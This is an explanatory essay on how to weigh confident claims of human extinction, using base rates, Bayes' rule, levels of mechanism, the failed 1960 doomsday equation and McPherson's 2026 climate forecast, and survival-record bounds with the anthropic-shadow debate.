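# Judging a confident claim of human extinction: base rates, reference classes and the need for a mechanism

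## The question and the terms it needs

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Researchers in several fields study possible causes, including asteroid impacts, engineered diseases, nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. Many of them describe risks that are small or of uncertain size. A few people instead make a *confident claim*, meaning they give extinction from one named cause a probability of about 90% or more. A forecaster who meets such a claim has to decide how far to believe it.

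Arguments over confident claims of human extinction tend to follow a similar pattern. One person says that a particular cause will certainly kill everyone. Another answers that humans have survived for about 300,000 years and that nobody has explained how the extinction would happen. A third replies that over 99% of all species are extinct, so our survival so far offers little reassurance.

People have published versions of all three positions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person) with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that a RAND team began its study with the hypothesis that nobody can describe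 a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. In *The life and death of the human species*, the evolutionary biologist Gee starts from other species, writing that "extinction is what happens to all species", and expects humans to die out within 10,000 years.

Each of these positions rests on different evidence, and none of them settles the matter alone. A survival record covers only the dangers that humans have already met. A missing explanation may mean that the claim is false, or only that nobody has worked the explanation out yet. The fate of other species shows that species end, but not what will end humans or when. The date matters because even if extinction were certain within Gee's 10,000 years and equally probable in every century, the chance for the next hundred years would be only 1%. An account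 of how a particular danger would cause extinction may be accurate at every step except the last, in which case some people would survive.

### Extinction, collapse and existential catastrophe

*Collapse* is the rapid loss of a society's political order, trade and population, which people may survive. *Existential catastrophe* is a broader term from philosophy, which the EA Forum's entry defines as an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would usually qualify, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples in which people live on: a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent worldwide tyranny, and a change in climate that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed. Greaves also points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. An undated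 claim that humans will go extinct is therefore true but uninformative, and the dispute is only about whether extinction will come early.

Nuclear war shows why evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for another. Proof that an all-out war would destroy every large state, stop world trade and starve most people would be excellent evidence for collapse. To show an existential catastrophe, researchers would also need evidence that the survivors would never rebuild. To show extinction, they would need evidence about the last people alive, such as fishing communities in the far south or herders a long way from any target. A war that killed 99.9% of the world's roughly eight billion people would still leave about eight million alive.

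Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about AI. They draw the route to catastrophe as a row of arrows that starts with a hazard and leads to its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the failure of recovery. They require a separate argument for each arrow. They also distinguish losing the ability to reproduce from extinction, since a population that can't have children may live for decades and may find a remedy.

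Public debate often conflates these outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation. The estimates in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) differ in the same way. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's board, wrote that if humans permanently lose control of superintelligence, "most people could die", which is short of extinction. Even a very high estimate needs to be checked for which outcome it covers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%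 with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero, but the 99% is for existential catastrophe, so Yampolskiy's estimate for extinction alone could be lower.

### Base rates and the outside view

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. For example, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2% a year. Raising the threshold to 10% of humanity lowers the rate to about 0.2% a year. At 100%, the count has to be zero because no one would survive an extinction to record it, so the count does not establish that the rate is zero.

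An *outside view* forecast is based on similar past cases, while an *inside view* forecast is based on the details of the case itself. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky drew this distinction in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), where they called the two the "external" and "internal" approaches. They had noticed that people planning a project think about its steps and neglect how long such projects usually take.

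In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls being on a team that was writing a school textbook and whose members guessed that they would finish in about two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this and still guessed about two years. The book took eight more years. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view here a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

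The two views can be combined. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. Experience suggests a correlation of about 0.6 between such guesses and actual sales. The editor should therefore keep 0.6 of the distance from the average:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

The weaker the forecaster's record, the closer the answer moves to the average.

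Kahneman and Tversky themselves raised the objection that a forecaster who always moves towards the average will hardly ever predict an unprecedented outcome, and human extinction would be one. They answered that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few such outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. That is a good answer for novels, where a false alarm and a missed best-seller do similar harm. It is weaker where one miss would be final, although even there the finality affects what people should do about a risk more than how probable they should think it. Kahneman and Tversky also accepted that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record. A large part of the dispute is over whether a new cause of extinction is one of these problems.

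People have come to use "outside view" for more than forecasting from past cases, as LessWrong's *inside outside view* entry mentions. The narrow sense is the useful one because it requires the speaker to name the cases.

For species, the base rate is an *extinction rate*, the probability per year that a species which has survived so far dies out. Biologists usually express this rate in extinctions per million species-years, or E/MSY. At 1 E/MSY, used here only for easy arithmetic, a species has a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. If a rate *r* stays constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is about e^(−*rt*). At 1 E/MSY, a species has a 74% chance of lasting 300,000 years and a 99.3% chance of being gone after five million. Its chance of dying out in any given century is about 0.01%. People who cite 300,000 years of human survival therefore need not disagree with people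 who cite all the extinct species, since the same low rate could produce both facts.

Real rates may not stay constant. *Natural risks*, such as asteroids, are dangers that our ancestors also faced. *Human-made risks*, such as nuclear weapons, are dangers that humans have created, and a long record from before they existed contains no trials of them. The record may also make the risk look lower than it is, because only survivors can examine it. This bias is called an *observer selection effect*. Near misses could offer a partial remedy. In a *population bottleneck*, numbers fall very low before they recover. Geneticists infer bottlenecks from living people's DNA by estimating the *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealised breeding population that would show the same genetic variation. It is usually smaller than the head count.

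### Changing a probability when evidence arrives

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose that one gearbox in ten is worn in a certain model of used car, so the odds of a worn gearbox are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 60% of worn gearboxes grind on a test drive and 10% of sound ones do. If this car grinds, the likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, and the odds become 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If it runs quietly, the ratio is 4/9, because 40% of worn gearboxes and 90% of sound ones run quietly, and the probability falls from 10% to just under 5%. Quiet running is only weak evidence against a fault because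 many worn gearboxes are quiet. Similarly, the weight of the absence of an explanation for an extinction claim depends on how probable it is that someone would have found one by now if the claim were true.

A *prior* is what a forecaster believed the odds were before the latest evidence came in. A base rate is a kind of data that can supply the prior, but the two are different, as Kahneman and Tversky warned. Where no good base rate exists, the prior has to come from somewhere else.

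### Three levels of mechanism

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is roughly a set of parts whose activities and interactions produce some result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) distinguishes mechanisms from correlations and from one thing merely following another, and adds that a mechanism may work only some of the time. For extinction, a *mechanism* is a causal chain, with links that someone can check one by one, from a cause to the death or lasting childlessness of every human group.

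People can describe such a chain in more or less detail. A full scenario for an asteroid impact gives every step: an object of a stated size hits a stated place, dust darkens the sky for a stated number of years, and harvests fail on each continent. It then follows every remaining group until its last member dies.

A kind of mechanism is a much shorter account of what reaches the last survivors and why they cannot recover. For the asteroid, it might be that darkness covers every place where food grows and outlasts every store of food. This doesn't specify which asteroid, when it hits, or who dies first, but a critic can still test it by comparing the length of the darkness with the size of the largest stores.

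A claim of human extinction that gives no mechanism rests only on a pattern or an analogy, such as the remark that asteroids have wiped out dominant animals before and humans are now the dominant animal.

These levels roughly follow a distinction that *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) draws for biology. A complete description has no gaps that make a step unintelligible. A "schema" is an abstract outline that scientists can fill in with known parts, and a "sketch" still contains black boxes. An argument that explains in detail how the cities fall and then jumps to the death of everyone is a sketch, because it leaves the step from collapse to extinction as a black box.

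The question is which level a confident claim needs. A full scenario seems too much to require. Nobody on Kahneman's team could have listed the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with officials that delayed the textbook, yet the record of similar teams was good reason to expect a delay. That forecast needed no mechanism because it could rest on this record. Someone who predicts human extinction from a new cause has no record of earlier human extinctions to rely on, so the prediction needs other support. People disagree about whether that support must at least identify a kind of mechanism, or whether general facts about the cause, such as its being far more capable than its opponents, are enough.

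### Could, likely and certain

"This could kill everyone", "this will probably kill everyone" and "this will certainly kill everyone" are three claims, and each needs different support.

One coherent route that contradicts nothing known is enough to show that extinction *could* happen. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes scenarios of this sort, in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans, and presents them as possible, not inevitable. A coherent route can still be wrong. Machamer, Darden and Craver recount that in 1954 James Watson, adapting an idea from George Gamow, proposed that the building blocks of proteins line up by dropping into shaped holes in RNA. The proposal used known kinds of parts and fitted the evidence of the time. Biologists then found that this RNA hardly varied between species whose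 DNA varied greatly, so its holes could not be arranging the building blocks of so many different proteins.

Showing that extinction is *likely*, meaning more probable than not, requires weighing the routes to it against the ways people might survive. Hubinger's "over 10%" is well short of that, though it would be an enormous risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two larger figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without specifying a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three figures are estimates for different questions, so nobody can rank or average them as they stand.

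An argument that extinction is *certain*, or close to it, must show more than that a route to extinction exists or is the most probable one. It must also leave almost no chance that the cause fails to arise, that people stop it, or that some group survives it. Bayes' rule shows how much stronger the evidence must be for a more confident claim. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts at 1%. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 11 raises the probability to 10%. Reaching 50% takes a ratio of 99, and reaching 90% takes 891.

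A conditional claim can sound stronger than it is. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans will go extinct *if* someone builds superintelligence, and they add that people can still prevent it. A reader who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of being built, and that extinction would then be 95% likely, would put the probability of extinction by this route at 47.5%.

### The order of the steps

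Kahneman and Tversky told forecasters to choose a reference class before consulting their impressions of the case, so that a vivid story would not determine their estimate. The same order suits an extinction claim, with some additions.

1. Write the claim down with its outcome, cause, period and conditions, so that "everyone dies" cannot slide into "most people die".
2. Collect the survival records of humans, other species, past bottlenecks and past societies, and take from each only the rate that it can support.
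3. Ask whether the named cause belongs with the cases behind those rates. If it is new, look for a better reference class and allow for a wider range of starting odds.
4. Examine the proposed mechanism link by link, with most attention to the last survivors.
5. If there is no mechanism, estimate how probable it is that someone would have found one by now if the claim were true, and lower the odds by that much and no more.
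6. Consider any argument that the outcome is predictable even though the route is not.
7. Settle on a number, and write down which new evidence would raise or lower it.

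## Stating an extinction claim so that it can be checked

People can mark most forecasts right or wrong once the date has passed. They can only ever mark an extinction forecast wrong, because nobody would remain to record that it had come true. A forecaster therefore needs a version of the claim that events can support or undermine well before the end. Getting one usually means rewriting what the speaker said so that it answers five questions:

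1. What happens: extinction, or something that people would survive?
2. What causes it, and does the claim hold only under some condition?
3. By when? A date needs an error range, and "by 2026" needs a decision about whether 2026 itself counts.
4. How probable is it? If the speaker gives no number, treat a plain "will" as 90% or more.
5. What would people see earlier if the claim were true that they would not see if it were false?

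The last question takes the most work. Suppose someone forecasts that heat will kill everyone by a certain year. Record summers before then would be weak evidence for the forecast, because they would also occur if the warming were harmful but survivable. Harvests failing on every continent at once would be much stronger evidence, because that is far more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong.

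Two well-known doomsday forecasts fell due in 2026, and they went wrong in different ways.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

In *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal Science, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to 24 published estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve reached infinity in late 2026.

In the simplest model of a population, the growth rate stays constant and the numbers double at fixed intervals. Biologists often add that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues supposed the opposite for humans. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might master its environment better and grow faster still. They therefore let the growth rate rise almost in proportion to the population, which leads to

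N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99,

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take about 33 years. In 2016 it would take about five. When τ reaches zero, N is infinite.

The curve matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7%, and the paper gave the date an error of 5.5 years either way. That range allows only for scatter in the data around this kind of curve, not for the chance that growth would stop following it. Even within the same family of curves, the date can move by decades. *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, gets a reasonable fit with an exponent of 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100. The paper also ran its equation backwards for fun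 and put the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

The five questions show how little the paper claimed about extinction. Its outcome is that the population "annihilates itself", and its only account of how is the line that our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death". It gives no probability. It does state a condition, in the subtitle: all this happens "if it grows as it has grown". And the equation supplies a clear early sign, because the growth rate has to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. A fair rewriting would be: *if the growth rate keeps rising with the population, crowding will kill everyone between 2021 and 2032.*

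Readers in 1960 could have seen that the condition would fail. *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), a Science news story reposted on Slashdot, recounts demographers' objection that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. On the curve, the doubling time falls to nine months about 18 months before doomsday, when there are about 120 billion people. Spread over all the world's land, they would be less crowded than people in Bangladesh are now, so the trend had to break before crowding could kill everyone.

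Even so, the forecast predicted population well for three decades. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The historian Alan MacEachern writes in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the actual population began to fall behind the forecast only around 1993. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms says the population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

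Anyone watching the growth rate would have had a warning much sooner. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out. The slowdown didn't show in the total population for years, partly because the actual population in 1960 was about 3 billion, already above the curve's 2.8 billion. By 2020 the curve was above 25 billion. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

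The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to James (2026), in *In 1963, the average woman on had about 5.3 children*. A newer analysis, described in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), suggests that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Cohen's criticism is true of von Foerster's equation but a little unfair to the paper, whose last page discusses a "peoplo-stat", a control to hold the population steady. The paper calculated that this control would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family, and the rate has since fallen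 by slightly more than half.

Von Foerster and his coauthors probably did not expect a doomsday at all. Cohen calls the exact day, 13 November, a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was tongue-in-cheek. According to Rocha, von Foerster expected limits of some kind to act, and wanted people to curb growth before finite resources curbed it for them. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, is less sure. Von Foerster's archive shows that he and his coauthors revised the wording for effect, changing "choke" to "be squeezed", but he also defended the article in print without ever saying it was a joke.

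The word "if" in the subtitle supports Rocha's reading. Much of the certainty came from the press. Time magazine mentioned some conditions in 1960, such as the absence of a nuclear war, but The New York Times reported that a physicist had "put a definite date on Doomsday".

### McPherson's forecast for 2026

Guy McPherson, a retired ecology professor at the University of Arizona, made a fully confident claim of human extinction. In the interview *On Imminent Human Extinction* (McPherson and Kanth, 2018), he predicted that "there will be no humans on Earth by 2026" because of climate change. He gave no probability, but when Kanth asked whether he could be wrong, he answered that any error in his evidence probably made the situation look better than it was.

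The predicted outcome, human extinction, is clear, but the date is less so, because McPherson also said that humans would lose their habitat before 2025 and that a few would live on "for a few years" afterwards. He had first expected extinction in about 100 years, then by 2050, 2035, 2030 and finally 2025, and said that he changed the date each time because evidence had accumulated.

Unlike the 1960 paper, the interview gives causes, most of which start with industry. Burning coal fills the air with particles that reflect sunlight and hide some of the warming from greenhouse gases. If industry continues, the gases build up, but if it collapses, the particles soon fall out and the temperature jumps. McPherson argued that in either case the climate changes faster than food plants can move, and people lose their habitat. He expected an ice-free Arctic Ocean to speed this up, citing a 2012 paper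 that projected one for 2016, give or take three years. He added that more than 450 nuclear power plants would melt down once civilisation failed.

Climate scientists have answered parts of this argument, mostly when other writers repeated it. *Denial and Alarmism in the Near-Term Extinction and Collapse Debate* (McIntosh, 2020) collects several of these replies. One concerns *Deep Adaptation*, a paper by the business professor Jem Bendell that cites McPherson on an "inevitable methane release" from the Arctic. Gavin Schmidt, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, called Bendell's account of Arctic methane "totally misleading" and his account of runaway climate change "nonsense".

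Another reply came from Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution, after the activist Roger Hallam said that climate change would kill six billion people this century. Caldeira knew of no climate model or sound published analysis that made this at all probable. His objection also applies to McPherson's claim, though he was not discussing it, because eight billion deaths by 2026 would mean more deaths in less time.

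None of the replies that McIntosh quotes deals with the particles, the sea ice or the reactors, so a forecaster has to judge those links on other grounds:

- The sea ice link failed on time. The window in the 2012 projection closed in 2019, and the Arctic Ocean still had ice in summer.
- The particles do mask some warming. But the sudden jump needs industry to collapse first, which it has not done, and McPherson gave Kanth no figure for how large the jump would be.
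- The meltdowns also depend on that collapse. McPherson himself said that the radiation might end all life "perhaps not at all".

The three sources supporting the forecast also relied on one another, so together they provide little more evidence than one. McIntosh points out that McPherson drew on Arctic News, a blog that projected up to 10°C of warming by 2026, and that Bendell drew on both.

McPherson's answer to the fifth question was his weakest. Kanth asked what would prove him wrong, other than the world not ending. He said it would take a reversal of the ongoing mass extinction of species and of the two "paradoxes" in his argument: the particle problem, and the need to remove more carbon dioxide from the air than any known technology can. All of these could continue for decades with billions of people still alive, so their continuing did not show whether he was right. A better version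 of the claim would have been: *with at least 90% probability, climate change will kill the last human by the end of 2026; the Arctic will be free of ice in summer by 2019, and harvests will be failing worldwide by the early 2020s.* Readers could then have sharply lowered their confidence in the forecast when the Arctic still had summer ice in 2019, seven years before the deadline.

In *Uninhabitable Earth Draws Near* (2026), posted on 24 November, McPherson accepted that he had "incorrectly predicted our extinction" and blamed the scholars whose work he had used. A month earlier, in *Means of Extinction* (2026), he had reached the eleventh item in a list of ways climate change could end the species. A longer list makes extinction more probable only if at least one item on it would kill the last survivors.

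The two forecasts needed different checks. Von Foerster and colleagues had a trend that fitted nearly 2,000 years of data, but they had no mechanism that would kill anyone, so checking their forecast meant asking what kept growth rising and whether it would last. McPherson had a mechanism, so checking his forecast meant testing each step in it.

### The record of failed doomsdays

Both forecasts now belong to a long list. Shendruk compiled about 280 dated predictions of doomsday, the earliest for the years 66 to 70 CE, and warns that the collection is far from complete. None of the dates that have passed brought a doomsday. The science writer Matt Ridley, among others, argues from failures like these, citing expert predictions from the 1960s and 1970s of mass famine and the end of oil.

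One could turn the record into a base rate. A standard rule of thumb gives something that has never happened in *n* trials a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. With 280 failures, that is about 0.4%.

The calculation doesn't work because of the observer selection effect. No list of past extinction forecasts could include a correct one, because nobody would have survived to compile it. People would therefore find only failed forecasts whether the danger over the centuries had been tiny or large.

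Most of the entries are also poor comparisons for a claim of human extinction. Shendruk notes that in most of them the destroyer is God. Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, argues that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity indestructible, which implies that many of these prophets were not forecasting extinction. For example, Scientific American recalled that the radio evangelist Harold Camping promised "Rapture and Judgment Day" for 21 May 2011, and a rapture by definition has survivors.

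Other forecasts were careless or fabricated, and a forecaster learns nothing from them about engineered diseases or nuclear war. The Saturday Evening Post's *Cancelling the Apocalypse* (2020) describes an 1873 book in which a 16th-century oracle foretold that the world would end in 1881, a prophecy the publisher later admitted inventing. Universe Today lists a 1910 scare that Halley's Comet would wrap the Earth in poisonous gas.

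The record is evidence about forecasters, because it shows that people confidently predict doom whether or not it is coming. Suppose someone publishes a confident prediction of extinction in 95% of decades when no extinction is near and in 99% of decades when one is. The likelihood ratio is then 99/95, or about 1.04, so such a prediction would raise a 1% probability of extinction to about 1.04%. Someone's confidence alone should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. A forecaster who has already named several wrong dates deserves even less trust, although an argument that others can check is no worse because of who made it.

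Forecasts of disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test, because people would be alive to confirm them. In 1968 the ecologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. His forecast failed, and that is real evidence against his method, which underrated how far people would adapt. A proper score would also count the warnings that came true and the disasters that nobody foresaw, which a list of famous mistakes leaves out. It would exclude warnings that people acted on, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000, which Universe Today mocks even though programmers had spent years repairing them.

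Shendruk finds that today's most prominent warnings rarely come with dates. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction if anyone builds superintelligence, but they give no date, so their prediction can fail only if someone builds it and people survive. Until then, a forecaster can test the claim only by examining its mechanism and looking for the signs it implies should come first.

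## What the human survival record shows

Humans have survived every asteroid impact, ice age, eruption and epidemic of at least the last 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that fact to set an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural causes. Survival is evidence about all natural dangers together, including unknown ones that could be missed by adding up the risks from a list.

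### An upper limit on natural risk

If humanity's extinction rate from natural causes, μ, has always been the same, its chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), by the earlier formula. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. At 1 in a million a year, it is 82%. Our survival is therefore about 400 million times more probable at the lower rate.

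Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ran this calculation in reverse. They took as a baseline an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival would have been almost certain, and looked for the rates that make survival 10, 100 or a million times less probable. For a factor of 10, e^(−μ*t*) must be about 1/10, so μ = 2.3/*t*. With *t* = 200,000 years, that is 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 0.11% a century. For a factor of a million, μ = 13.8/*t*, which is 1 in 14,000 a year, or about 0.7% a century.

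The extinction rate we infer from human survival depends on when the record starts. Fossils of modern-looking people are about 195,000 years old in Ethiopia and about 315,000 years old in Morocco, though the Moroccan skulls may be more primitive. Our ancestors split from those of the Neanderthals roughly 588,000 years ago, and the genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old. Each entry below gives the yearly extinction rate, with the chance per century in brackets.

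| Length of record | Rate making survival 10 times less probable | 100 times less probable | A million times less probable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 (0.11%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.23%) | 1 in 14,000 (0.7%) |
| 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 68,000 (0.15%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.44%) |
| 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 128,000 (0.08%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.23%) |
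| 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 430,000 (0.02%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

These rates are upper limits. The true rate could be far lower, because we would also have survived if the risk were zero. If the rate varied, the same formula limits its average over the period.

A likelihood ratio has to be combined with a prior to give the odds between two extinction rates. Someone who began by thinking a rate of 1 in 14,000 was a million times more probable than a tiny one would end up thinking the two equally probable. Hardly anyone has a reason to start with that prior, which is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues hold the 1 in 14,000 ceiling with "near certainty". They have only "modest confidence" in the ceiling of 1 in 87,000.

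The survival record rules out confident claims that a natural danger will kill everyone this century, if the danger is no worse than it used to be. If such a danger had a 90% chance of killing everyone in a century, humans would have had a 10% chance of surviving each of the last 2,000 centuries and a 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ chance of surviving them all. Forecasts over longer periods, such as Gee's 10,000 years, are harder to rule out. A constant annual risk of 1 in 87,000 gives an 11% chance of extinction in that time, and even 1 in 14,000 gives only about 50%, so a confident version of Gee's forecast would need a danger that is new or growing.

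The bottom row of the table needs more caution than the others because it puts a limit on the extinction rate of a whole genus, while a claim of human extinction is about one species. No single species of *Homo* has lasted 2 million years. The genus survived because one line of descent continued through a succession of species, and every species except ours has died out. Half of the known hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted less than about 620,000 years in the fossil record. Every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back nearly 4 billion years. If the formula counted survival that far back, even a frog species with 30 members left would appear to have an extinction rate below 1 in a billion a year.

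The longer record is still useful for global catastrophes, because an asteroid that could kill all of today's humans would probably have killed every *Homo* species when their populations were smaller and less widespread. The record is much less useful for the ordinary ways a single species disappears, such as losing out to a competitor. The rows that start with *Homo sapiens* are therefore safer to use for natural risk as a whole.

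Geology provides a separate check. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and the vast lava floods that geologists link to mass extinctions happen every 20 to 30 million years. Both rates are far below every ceiling in the table. Very large volcanic eruptions may be the exception. A recent estimate is that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen once every 17,000 years. At that rate, about a dozen would have happened in 200,000 years, and people survived them all.

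### The anthropic shadow

That last argument is subject to an observer selection effect, because nobody would be here to count the eruptions if one had killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore underestimate the dangers that could have prevented their existence. The "shadow" is the part of possible history that no survivor could observe.

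Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and kills everyone 90% of the time. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive it on 50. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 with people, and only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who used that frequency would put the risk at about 9% when it was really 50%. If the eruption always killed everyone, no survivor would find one in the record, however common it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past should give us no confidence about the risk of such events.

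They apply this only to dangers whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from the Earth's own history. Astronomers can also look for asteroids directly and count exploding stars in other galaxies, and the bias affects that evidence much less.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already warned that the Earth's long survival gives "a false sense of security", and looked for evidence without this problem. If catastrophes often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that planet-destroying catastrophes from natural causes happen at most once in a billion years.

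Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their bound against the objection. A species has to develop the ability to date its fossils and work out how long it has lasted, an ability they call "observerhood". They asked how probable a 200,000-year record would be, given that humans became observers before dying out. The answer depends on how observerhood arises, so they tried four models.

In the simplest, a single chance event makes observers possible, such as a mutation that leads to language, and it is equally probable every year. The correction turns out to be small. Even if the event would take billions of years on average, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. In that extreme case, the probability of the record changes from e^(−μ*t*) to

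(1 + μ*t*) × e^(−μ*t*),

and the new factor grows far too slowly to make up for the shrinking exponential.

Dangerous worlds produce observers early or not at all. Suppose that species like ours typically last 1,000 years but would need a million years on average to produce observers. Nearly all of them die out first. The few that produce observers do so unusually quickly, after about 1,000 years, so those observers look back on a short survival record. Ours is long, so we probably don't live in such a world.

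Two of the other models make early observers less probable. In one, the chance of observers appearing rises over time, perhaps because the population grows. In the other, several steps have to happen in order before observers can appear. With two steps, observers in the dangerous world above would still find a record of only about 2,000 years. The bias becomes serious only in extreme versions. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000, observers should expect a 200,000-year record only if there are at least about 16 steps, and the chance of observers appearing within the first 10,000 years is then less than one in a trillion.

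The fourth model escapes the bound. It assumes that observerhood always takes exactly the same time, τ years, so the probability of the record becomes

e^(−μ(*t* − τ)).

Only the years after τ, the time observers always need to appear, count as evidence about the extinction rate. If τ is 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years count, and the ceiling on the rate rises from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 2,200, or 4.5% a century. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the record sets no ceiling, because anyone who checked would find a long record of survival, however dangerous their world was.

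Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, it requires humans to have survived against odds of about 500 million to 1 (they put it at 200 million), yet it assumes science had no chance of arriving early. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is good evidence that the timing of human development was partly luck, but weaker evidence that anyone could have been dating fossils 100,000 years ago.

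### Thomas's reply

The Oxford philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks there is no bias to correct. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers and then asked what the rest of the record adds. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and they left it out. What we actually know is that humans have become observers by now and are still alive. The probability of both is

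(chance that observerhood takes less than *t* years) × e^(−μ*t*).

The chance in brackets is the same for every value of μ, so it doesn't affect how the rates compare and drops out. This leaves the original formula, even if observerhood takes a fixed time.

Thomas asks the reader to imagine a historian on Mars, whose existence never depended on Earth avoiding catastrophe. She sees that humans have survived for 200,000 years and concludes that the extinction rate is low. A historian on Earth has the same records and knows only one more thing, that he is on Earth. Thomas sees no reason why he should learn anything about eruptions from that. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier online essay, uses the example of a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green.

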